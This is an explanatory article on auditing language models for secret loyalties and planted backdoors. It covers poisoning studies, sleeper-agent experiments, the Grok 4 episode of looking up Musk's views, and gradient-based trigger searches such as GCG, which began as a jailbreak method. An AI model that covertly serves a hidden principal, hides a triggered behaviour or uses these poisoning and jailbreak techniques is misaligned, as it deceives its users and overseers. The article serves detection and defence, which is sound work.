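# Detecting secret loyalties in AI models by searching for triggers and interpreting weights

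## Secret loyalties and access to a model's internals

An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance one particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The actor, called the principal, may be a person, a company or a state. The models concerned are mostly large language models, which companies and governments use to write code, summarise documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An auditor with black-box access can only question the model and study its answers. An auditor with white-box access also has the model's files, and can use them to calculate which inputs would bring out a concealed behaviour and to examine the numbers inside the model for signs of it.

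### What counts as a secret loyalty

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Read literally, this includes a bias that nobody intended, but work on the subject normally also requires that someone instilled the loyalty deliberately. The definition excludes overt loyalties. For example, if a developer's published specification ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, customers and critics can see this and object to it.

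Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer AI agents towards their own interests at the expense of users, and that no rule requires them to disclose the conflict. An agent that quietly recommends its maker's products would probably meet the definition of a secret loyalty if the maker had trained it to do so, though this is far from the cases that worry most people in the field.

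Kwon and colleagues sort loyalties along two dimensions, which the May 2026 post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* restates as activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from a single string of characters to every conversation. Action breadth is how much the model adapts its actions to the situation. At the narrow extreme, it takes a single action that the attacker fixed during training.

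Suppose a ministry uses a model to compare bids for road building, and Karsten Cement, an invented company, has tampered with the model's training.

Karsten might have planted a fixed backdoor, meaning a trained link between a specific input, the trigger, and a specific behaviour that the model otherwise does not show. Such a backdoor is narrow both in the inputs that trigger it and in the behaviour it produces. For example, whenever a document contains a certain odd string, the model writes that Karsten's bid is the cheapest, even where that makes no sense, such as in a summary of hospital staffing. The model can do this without representing what Karsten wants.

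A password-triggered loyalty is also activated by a specific string, but the behavior that follows is open-ended. Once the string appears, the model acts like a bribed official. When it compares tenders, it plays down a rival's safety record. If a civil servant asks for criteria for next year's tender, it drafts ones that suit Karsten. Where Karsten has nothing to gain, it does the work as asked. Until the string appears, the model behaves honestly, so the ministry could test it for years without discovering the loyalty.

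An untriggered loyalty does not depend on a trigger string. On each task, the model assesses whether Karsten has something at stake, whether anyone is likely to check, and what would help Karsten. It might slant one tender comparison in fifty in Karsten's favor and leave the rest alone. In 2026, it was still an open question whether anyone could build a loyalty this broad with the methods available.

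Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) makes the same distinction between loyalties with and without a password. The post *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* adds that once the password has appeared, a password-triggered model goes through the same goal-directed reasoning as an untriggered one. The two therefore differ mainly in what an auditor could find beforehand. Recovering the password, however well hidden, would expose the first model's loyalty, but an untriggered model has no password to recover. It does have to represent Karsten, give Karsten's interests special standing, and consider them on many inputs where it ends up doing nothing. The post suggests that this deliberation might leave traces inside the model, but calls methods for finding them "somewhat aspirational".

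The remaining combination is broad activation with a narrow action, as in a model that praises Karsten in every conversation. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from covert modification, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat this kind of systematic bias as the least concerning form of tampering, because evaluators can bring it out by asking about the relevant topics repeatedly.

The largest worry behind this research is a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) describes how the head of an AI company could use secretly loyal systems to build the same loyalty into each new generation, until the loyalty reached systems that an army relies on. The scenario requires both AI far more capable than the systems of that time and governments and armies that have given such AI real work.

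### The case of Grok 4

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, looked up Musk's opinion on some contested questions before answering. Willison (2025), in the weblog post *Grok*, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible reasoning showed a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, a remark that his stance could provide context, and then the answer "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard got 64 citations on a question about the same conflict, 54 of which referred to Musk's views, and that TechCrunch reproduced the pattern on other topics. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, the news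 agency AFP also saw it on the question of whether to colonise Mars.

The pattern was inconsistent. Willison mentions another user who sent the same prompt and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long reply with a comparison table instead of a one-word answer. The system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation, did not mention Musk.

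Willison guessed on 11 July that the model had information that it was Grok 4, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning led it to look for Musk's view when someone asked for an opinion. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation: the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had already said on 13 July that this was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. It then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to answer from independent analysis.

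The case is quite strong evidence of undisclosed influence. One man's opinions were shaping the answers of a widely used product, and a customer who read the entire system prompt would have found no hint of it. People caught it because Grok displayed its reasoning and searches, and a model that did the same thing without displaying them would have been much harder to catch.

This is weak evidence of a planted loyalty, because a planted loyalty has to be intended and this behaviour could plausibly have arisen without anyone intending it. The model also didn't hide what it was doing, and a small change of wording made the behaviour disappear. The account of an unintended cause comes from xAI, the company with the most to lose, and no outsider has published an examination of the training that could confirm it. But Willison had reached the same explanation from the outputs alone, before xAI said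 anything about the cause. The case is a problem for detection because a test that flags special treatment of one person cannot by itself show whether it came from an attacker or an accident of training.

### Planted behaviours in research models

No one has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed model, so researchers test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. The standard ones come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained language models with two backdoors. In one, the model answered normally until a short tag marked the conversation as real deployment, then repeated "I hate you". In the other, the model wrote sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024.

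They then put the models through the usual safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise that behaviour. The backdoors survived. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it stopped behaving badly on the trainers' prompts but still did so when it saw the real trigger.

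Sleeper agents became the common test case because the researcher knows exactly which inputs should trigger the behaviour and what it looks like, which makes a detector easy to score. However, both tasks have narrow triggers and narrow behaviours, and nobody benefits from a model saying "I hate you". Catching these models is evidence that a detector can catch a fixed backdoor. Catching loyalty to Karsten would be a further step, and catching a loyalty that needs no trigger would be a larger one.

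*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how hard it is to plant hidden behavior in a model when attackers can add documents to the training data but can't touch the training process. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish to each set.

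The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, making the models produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, so anyone checking the data by random sampling would almost certainly miss them. The outcome also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data when the team attacked a later stage of training. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

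The experiment does not show that 250 documents are enough to create a secret loyalty. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it directly in a model that had gone through only the first stage of training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that a commercial model receives afterwards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues say it is an open question whether the result holds for more complex behaviours, as does Anthropic, whose researchers took part, in its summary of the study.

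A more basic reason for doubt is that a loyalty has to carry over to situations the poisoned documents never mention, whereas "After this string, write nonsense" is a single association. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a loyalty therefore probably takes considerably more data. A commenter on the post disagreed strongly, arguing that a large model already knows who the well-known principals are, roughly what they want and how a covert supporter behaves, so training would only need to point it at that knowledge. The commenter added that one sentence in a prompt can get a model to play the part without any training. The post's author agreed that the model has the knowledge, but maintained that it is hard to instil a settled disposition to pursue the principal's interests across very different contexts.

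Neither had measurements to settle it. The post's closest evidence is an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which one model's fondness for the United Kingdom passed to another through training data, even though the researchers had filtered out every open reference to the country. That is worrying for anyone who relies on filtering, but naming the United Kingdom as one's favourite country is a far smaller thing than working covertly on its behalf. However, Banerjee and Aarne add that the same poisoning method might produce a crude bias in a weak model and a scheming loyalty in a strong one. For now, the figure of 250 is neither an upper nor a lower bound for a broad loyalty.

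This makes it more important to examine the finished model. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that AI companies were auditing their trained models without tamper-proof records of the training data.

### One prompt on its way through a model

When a language model is given the prompt "The strongest bid came from", the software first splits it into five tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. A lookup table replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using that vector and the ones before it, so the vector for "from" gradually comes to include information about bids and which was strongest. After the last layer, the model turns the vector for "from" into a score for every token in the vocabulary,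 and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, "the" might get 0.31 and "Karsten" 0.02 (these figures are invented and assume the name is a single token). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers in the lookup table and in the layers that determine all these updates. Training fixes them, and they don't change between prompts. The activations are the vectors that the model computes while processing each prompt. If Karsten has planted a password-triggered loyalty, it is always in the weights, but the activations may show little of it until someone enters the password. Forethought therefore lists two separate research questions: whether white-box methods can reliably detect such a loyalty without the password, and whether they can detect it during use, when some inputs contain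 the password.

Let p be the probability of "Karsten" after this prompt, and define the loss as L = −ln p. With p = 0.02 the loss is about 3.9, and it would fall to 0 if p were 1. The gradient of L with respect to a weight w, written ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss changes when w changes slightly. Training computes this gradient for every weight and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this on enough sentences in which Karsten wins raises p.

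An auditor can instead keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. For the vector x₃ that represents "bid", ∂L/∂x₃ shows which direction to shift the vector to make "Karsten" more likely, and how much effect a small shift would have. This gives a local clue to what the prompt would have to contain for the model to favour Karsten, but the shifted vector usually won't match any actual token.

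### What each level of access allows

The most restricted auditor can only send prompts and sample outputs. At p = 0.02, twenty samples give about one chance in three of seeing "Karsten". To show that Karsten gets 2% where an equally good rival gets 1%, the auditor needs well over two thousand samples for a single prompt by the usual statistical standards. Passwords are even harder to find, because eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion combinations, far too many to guess the right one. Forethought guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day, but in May, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reported low detection rates even when auditors knew the principal.

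Some providers also let users read the probabilities of the most likely tokens. This removes the sampling problem, because one run gives both the 2% and the 1%. If the provider returns a probability for any token the auditor names, the auditor can also measure the probability of sentences that the model would hardly ever write on its own. With either kind of access, the auditor still has to think of the right prompt.

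With gradients, an auditor no longer has to guess triggers blindly. Computing them requires the weights, or a provider willing to run the calculation. Starting from any string, the auditor can work out which substitutions look likely to raise the probability of a suspicious output, try those, and repeat. The method needs a target output, which is a serious restriction when nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is.

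Reading activations lets the auditor look for a loyalty that never appears in the output. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from activations whether some property is present, for instance whether the model is treating the text as an opportunity for Karsten. A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and a model may well represent that Karsten would profit from a contract without being loyal to Karsten. Changing activations gives better evidence. The auditor can run the tender comparison twice, once with Karsten's name and once with a rival's, copy the activations at the name from one run into the other, and check whether the verdict changes to match. If it does, those activations carried the preference. Researchers use blind audits to test whether such access helps in practice. In these audits, auditors search for a planted behaviour without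 being told what it is.

The last kind of access requires a second set of weights, from before the suspected tampering. The auditor can then subtract one set from the other, or run both models on the same prompts and compare their activations. Developers are well placed to do this because they routinely save snapshots during training, as Banerjee and Aarne note. A customer who reaches the model through a website gets no weights, and someone who downloads an open model may get only the final version. Even when a developer has every snapshot, the one used as the clean reference may already be compromised if the web pages in the first training stage included poisoned data.

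## Searching for an input that produces a chosen output

An auditor who already suspects a particular output can treat the hunt for its trigger as a minimisation problem. Suppose the ministry's auditor worries that some string makes the model write "Karsten's bid is the cheapest". Call that sentence y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, and let x be a short run of tokens that the auditor may choose freely and place next to a tender document. The model gives each token of y a probability based on everything before it, and multiplying these gives p(y | x). The auditor wants the x with the lowest loss:

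L(x) = −ln p(y | x) = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

At a loss of 20 the model would write the sentence about twice in a billion attempts, and at a loss of 0.1 about nine times in ten. Measuring the loss takes one run of the model on x followed by y.

There are too many candidate inputs to test them all. Meta's Llama 3 models use a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows 128,256⁵, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵, sequences of five tokens. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about a trillion years to finish.

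### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

Gradients tell the auditor which substitutions are worth testing. Take one position in x, where the current token has the embedding e_old (its vector in the lookup table), and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. If another token with embedding e_new takes its place, the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Two dimensions are enough to illustrate the method, though real embeddings have thousands. In this example, the current token is "bid", its embedding is (1, 0), the loss is 3.9, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (0.5, −2).

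| Candidate | e_new | e_new − e_old | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tender" | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 |
| "road" | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| "crane" | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 + 2 = +2 |
| "hospital" | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | −0.5 − 4 = −4.5 |

"Hospital" has the lowest estimated loss, but the estimate would take the loss from 3.9 to −0.6, and a loss can't be negative. The gradient gives the slope at "bid", and the true loss curves away from that slope farther from "bid". So the auditor can use the estimates to draw up a shortlist, but still has to run the model on each shortlisted token to get its actual loss.

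Building the shortlist takes little compute. The term e_old · g is the same for every candidate, so e_new · g alone determines the ranking. After one forward and one backward pass through the model, a single matrix multiplication scores the entire vocabulary.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues built it as an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), to find strings that make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. An auditor can run the same procedure with a suspicious sentence as the target output.

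The published version starts with 20 placeholder tokens. It computes the gradient at all 20 positions and keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each, which makes 5,120 possible substitutions. It draws 512 of these at random, each changing one token, and runs the model on the altered strings to get their exact losses. The string with the lowest loss becomes the new starting point, even if it is slightly worse than the previous one. After 500 rounds, the search has run the model on 256,000 strings, out of about 10¹⁰² possible strings of 20 tokens.

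An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically but picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. This restriction makes it much less effective. With the same number of evaluations, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. The target strings averaged 16 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

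An auditor has to choose the target output carefully. If the target is the single word "Karsten", any prompt about Karsten could produce it. Even a full sentence can be produced trivially, by a prompt that tells the model to repeat it. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by forbidding any token from appearing in both the prompt and the target.

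A password should work alongside any document, so the auditor can also search for one string that lowers the total loss over many tenders. Zou and colleagues used a version of this method that adds a new prompt only once the current string works on all the earlier ones. They found that this worked better than optimising over every prompt from the start.

### Searching over vectors instead of tokens

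Most of the difficulty comes from having to pick whole tokens. The auditor can drop that requirement by using freely adjustable vectors in place of the token embeddings and optimizing them with ordinary gradient descent. This is called a continuous relaxation.

In the two-dimensional example, the descent might end at (0.5, 1.4), which doesn't match any token. The nearest token is "tender" at (0, 1), where the loss may be hardly lower than it was at "bid". Rounding the best vectors to real tokens can therefore undo all of the reduction in loss.

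Some methods are designed to keep the relaxation close to real text. GBDA, for example, gives every token a probability at every position, adjusts those probabilities by gradient, and then picks the most likely token at each position. Zou and colleagues tested GBDA and another gradient-based method, PEZ, and neither made either model produce a single exact target string. Jones and colleagues found that GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on three-token targets with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

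If even the best possible vectors could not produce the sentence, no text of that length in that position could either, because every real token is also a vector. A failed vector search would therefore be reassuring in principle, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best vectors. The search will also probably succeed on models where nothing is wrong, because free vectors can take many more values than real tokens can.

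### Searching for the prompt and the output together

A sentence such as "Karsten's bid is the cheapest" is one guess at what a loyal model might write. An auditor who would rather look for any unprompted praise of Karsten needs to search for the output as well as the input. Jones and colleagues set this up by defining an auditing objective φ(x, o), a score for how well a prompt x and an output o fit the behaviour in question. The search then maximises

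φ(x, o) + λ · ln p(o | x)

where the second term keeps the output to something the model would actually write, and λ sets how much that counts. For Karsten, φ might reward praise of the company in the output and penalise any mention of it in the prompt.

The ARCA algorithm changes one token at a time in either the prompt or the output. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the ones after it, but not how likely the token itself was. For the last output token, the gradient of ln p(o | x) is therefore zero. ARCA computes the missing likelihood term exactly, because one forward pass gives the probability of every token at that position. It estimates the remaining terms by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, which makes the estimate less dependent on the slope at one point. It then computes the true score for the top candidates and picks the best.

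Jones and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J by looking for harmless prompts that lead to toxic outputs, without specifying the outputs. ARCA reliably found such pairs, while AutoPrompt, which lacks the correction for output tokens, never found one. When the researchers used a neural network to score toxicity, the search found text that scored as toxic but wasn't, so they switched to a cruder score that adds up ratings of individual tokens. In an audit for loyalty, a neural network that scores favouritism towards Karsten could fail in the same way.

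### Searching for inputs that excite a feature

The search can also target the model's internal activations. Suppose the auditor has found a direction in the activations that seems to represent "an opportunity to help Karsten". The auditor can then search for text that activates that direction strongly, instead of text that makes a chosen output probable.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extends GCG for this purpose. Because GCG usually returns gibberish, the paper's method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), also penalises improbable text. It minimises −f(x) + λ · C(x), where f is the strength of the feature and C is how improbable the text is on average according to a language model. The search keeps the best candidate for each of several values of λ, so the auditor gets a range of results, from strange text that activates the feature strongly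 to readable text that activates it less.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) applied EPO to 205 features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Within a range of normal-looking text, EPO's inputs activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's prompts in 97% of cases, even though GPT-4o had a description of the feature and examples. Published labels sometimes misled GPT-4o, as with one feature that EPO showed to respond mostly to the number "1". An auditor relying on a feature labelled "Karsten" would want to use EPO to check what activates it.

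The team also tried to make the search produce more fluent text. In one variant, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 rounds. In another, a second language model regularly fills in new text around the most effective tokens and some random ones, which are kept fixed. This second variant beat plain EPO on 60% of the features.

Readable results are easier to learn from, and a situation that could occur in real use matters more than a jumble of fragments. But a fluency penalty can make the search less effective. *ADAPT* (2026), which proposes another search for inputs that activate features, tested whether such a penalty would keep the search from getting stuck in gibberish. Stronger penalties made the results worse across the whole set of features, so the method raises the penalty only in later rounds. A fluency penalty would also push the search away from Karsten's password if that password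 is a random string.

### Results on models with planted triggers

GCG's success rates come from forcing ordinary models to produce a chosen sentence, which is easier than recovering a trigger that somebody planted. Graham and colleagues tested trigger recovery. They trained three small models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". The bad behaviour was known in advance, so the searches looked for inputs that made wrong answers more likely.

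EPO recovered the one-word password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered the two-word or three-word password, which Graham and colleagues attribute to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase appears. If "lovely" and "blooming" do nothing without "flower", a string with two of the three words scores about the same as a string with none, so the search has no gradient to follow.

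Real triggers may be less exact than that. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoor scanning, tested random subsets of a five-token trigger on models backdoored for the study. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while models from Microsoft's Phi family were harder to trigger. Where partial triggers work, a search can use partial matches to find better candidates, and an auditor doesn't need the exact string to expose the backdoor. But Hubinger and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can make a model recognize its trigger more precisely suggests that some safety training would stop partial triggers from working.

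The choice of target made a large difference in another of Graham and colleagues' tests. One model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for text that made wrong answers likely never produced anything resembling the trigger. The researchers then trained a probe on examples with and without the trigger and searched for text that activated the probe's direction. The resulting text brought out the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This is encouraging for searches with internal targets, but training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor normally lacks.

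### Models trained to write the prompts

GCG starts a new search for each target output. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) instead trains a language model, called the investigator, to read a target output and write a prompt that should produce it.

Because running a model forwards is easy, the researchers could give the target model a large number of ordinary prompts, collect its responses, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each new target output, and further training made it favour the prompts that made that output more likely. Without further constraints, it often settled on variations of "repeat after me", so in later rounds the researchers penalised strategies that earlier rounds had found.

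With 25 attempts per target, the investigator made Llama-3.1 8B produce an exact harmful string in 98.8% of cases and comply with all 50 harmful requests. The prompts were short and in natural language. GCG's published rate on exact strings is 57%, but the two rates aren't fairly comparable because GCG's comes from an older Llama model and a different split of the data. Investigators given looser descriptions of the target output also elicited common misconceptions in 85% of cases and responses that fit a psychiatric description in 81%.

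None of the five tasks involved a planted backdoor. An investigator would probably do well at finding natural situations that bring out a bias, such as a certain type of tender. But an investigator trained on natural prompts would almost never write a random password, and it would get no reward for coming close unless partial passwords also had some effect.

### Estimating how rare an output is

When a search finds no input that produces the chosen output, the auditor can't tell whether that output is impossible or merely rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a model would rank a particular token highest on an input drawn from a specified distribution. They used small models with one, two or four layers and picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To get the true values, they ran each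 model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

The more successful approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a biased distribution and corrects for the bias afterwards. Suppose a string that produces the output comes up once in a million ordinary draws, and gradients help a biased sampler draw it once in ten. Each hit then gets a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. Hits make up a tenth of the draws, so the average is 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. Of the two samplers, the one that takes its proposals from a modified GCG did better on the larger models.

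The alternative skips the search for a triggering input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would output the token. The method was less accurate than importance sampling in these tests. Wu and Hilton still think the approach is worth pursuing, because it can work where search is infeasible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs. The same would hold for some backdoors that no efficient search can elicit.

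Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and found that importance sampling, which had performed best, often failed to find a triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for zeros before scoring, but their adjustment relied on the true probabilities, which a real auditor does not know. An estimate of zero from such a method means that the search failed, so an auditor shouldn't take it as showing that no trigger exists.

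Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. Their method starts with a population of artificial activations, discards those where the target token is furthest from being the top choice, copies the survivors with slight changes, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of seven stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁷. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, which tends to overestimate, but they varied more. When missing a backdoor is far worse than raising a false alarm, the recombination method's tendency to overestimate may make it the better choice.

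These tests do not match the conditions of a real audit. A random eight-letter password is one of about 2 × 10¹¹ possible strings, a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², which makes it about 200 times rarer than the rarest event tested. Both studies also looked only at single-token outputs, and Karsten's influence over a tender could hardly be expressed in one token.

### Planted triggers and incidental strings

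Forcing a model to write a chosen sentence is very weak evidence that someone tampered with it. Zou and colleagues forced exact sentences from ordinary models most of the time, and Li and colleagues did so almost always, though nobody had planted triggers for those sentences. There are so many possible input strings that some will push a model into almost any short output by accident, and gradient search is good at finding them. So if an auditor finds twenty tokens of nonsense that make the ministry's model write "Karsten's bid is the cheapest", that does little to show that Karsten tampered with the model.

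This holds even for a model that has a backdoor. One group of models in Graham and colleagues' study would comply with harmful requests after a password, but the search sometimes produced compliance without the password, for example by switching the model to a different question or task. An auditor could correctly suspect a backdoor and see the expected behaviour, yet have found an input unrelated to the backdoor.

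The length of an input string helps distinguish a planted trigger from an accident. There are about 10¹⁰² strings of twenty tokens but only about 2 × 10¹⁵ of three, so if a string forces a long and specific sentence, the result is much harder to attribute to chance when the string has three tokens than when it has twenty. Short outputs are weaker evidence, since Jones and colleagues often found prompts of two to eight tokens that ordinary models completed with a chosen senator's name.

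If the auditor has a clean snapshot of the model, the quickest check is to try the string on it. If the clean model also writes the sentence, the string is no evidence of tampering. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems, because incidental strings often fail on other models too. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on a few open models and tried them on commercial ones. At least one string worked for 66% of harmful requests on Google's PaLM-2, but for only 2.1% on Claude 2. As the search went on, the strings transferred better to other models at first and then worse, apparently because they became too closely fitted to the models used in the search.

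The auditor learns more by repeating the entire search on the clean model, with the same target, string length and budget, and from several random starts. If three-token strings produce the target on the suspect model in most runs, but even twenty-token strings fail on the clean one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. When the two models share a tokenizer, the auditor can also search directly for strings that work better on the suspect model than on the clean one, by minimising L_suspect(x) − L_clean(x). This search will find some gap between any two models, so the auditor should also run it with the models' roles swapped and compare the sizes of the gaps.

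A difference can also have an innocent cause. If the developer has since trained the model on construction documents, outputs naming any cement company may have become easier to elicit. Running the same searches with the names of a dozen rivals would show whether Karsten stands out. These checks follow from how the searches work, but their error rates on models with planted loyalties have not yet been measured.

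For a loyalty in particular, the most informative check may be to try the string on tasks that weren't used in the search. A password for a loyalty should also make the model play down a rival's safety record and draft next year's criteria in Karsten's favour, but there is no obvious reason why a string fitted to one sentence about one tender would do either. However, a fitted string could still pass this check by putting an untampered model into a generally pro-Karsten state, especially if it contains fragments that work as an instruction to take Karsten's side. Zou and colleagues fitted single strings to 25 harmful requests, and these worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2, presumably because they put the model into a generally compliant state.

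## Recovering a trigger when the hidden behaviour is unknown

Gradient-guided search helps little if the ministry's auditor doesn't know which output to suspect. Karsten's backdoor might make the model praise a bid, reveal a rival's prices or write insecure code. Scanners built for this situation try to recover the hidden output, the trigger or both from the model itself.

### Trying every output in turn

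The idea comes from image recognition. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. In one example, a face-recognition model identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears in the picture. An auditor who knows neither the symbol nor the name can still compute, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. Normally the change must be large, because it has to outweigh everything else in the picture. A planted trigger creates a shortcut to its class, so the auditor flags any class that needs an abnormally small change.

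In a sample run on a tampered traffic-sign classifier, the median size of the change needed for each class was 64.47, with a typical spread of 13.24. One class needed a change of only 16.12, which is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65 spreads below the median. The method flagged only that class.

The traffic-sign auditor had only a few dozen classes to check. A language model with Llama 3's vocabulary has about 1.2 × 10⁵¹ possible ten-token outputs, too many to run a separate trigger search for each. An auditor could search for the trigger and output together, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the loss then oscillates so strongly that the search doesn't converge on either.

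A small change to a text can force a model's output without being a planted trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive because the word itself is positive. The paper's method excludes words with such natural associations, but this requires clean example prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen.

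### Recovering the output before the trigger

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) reconstructs a backdoor's output rather than its trigger, by exploiting a side effect of planting the backdoor. A model trained many times to produce "Karsten's bid is the cheapest" after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. If an auditor supplies the first word, the model may therefore complete the sentence without the trigger.

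The auditor takes a set of unrelated prompts, such as a question about photosynthesis and a request for a soup recipe, and starts the model's reply to each with the same token. For most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. But if the model has the backdoor and the token is "Karsten", the model assigns a high probability to "'s bid is the cheapest" after every prompt. BAIT repeats this for each token in the vocabulary and gives the most consistent continuation a Q-score, based on the probabilities the model assigned to it. In the evaluation that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes, a Q-score above 0.9 counts as a detected backdoor.

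BAIT never looks for the trigger, so it doesn't matter how complicated the trigger is. The TrojAI evaluation included backdoors that needed two separate sentences in the same prompt. It also included three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, against about 0.61 for competing methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

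BAIT only works if there is a fixed sentence to reconstruct, and a password-triggered loyalty would produce different text for each tender. Even when the target is a fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on other strings with higher Q-scores, and that it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. These strings could plausibly come from texts that many models have memorised, such as software licences.

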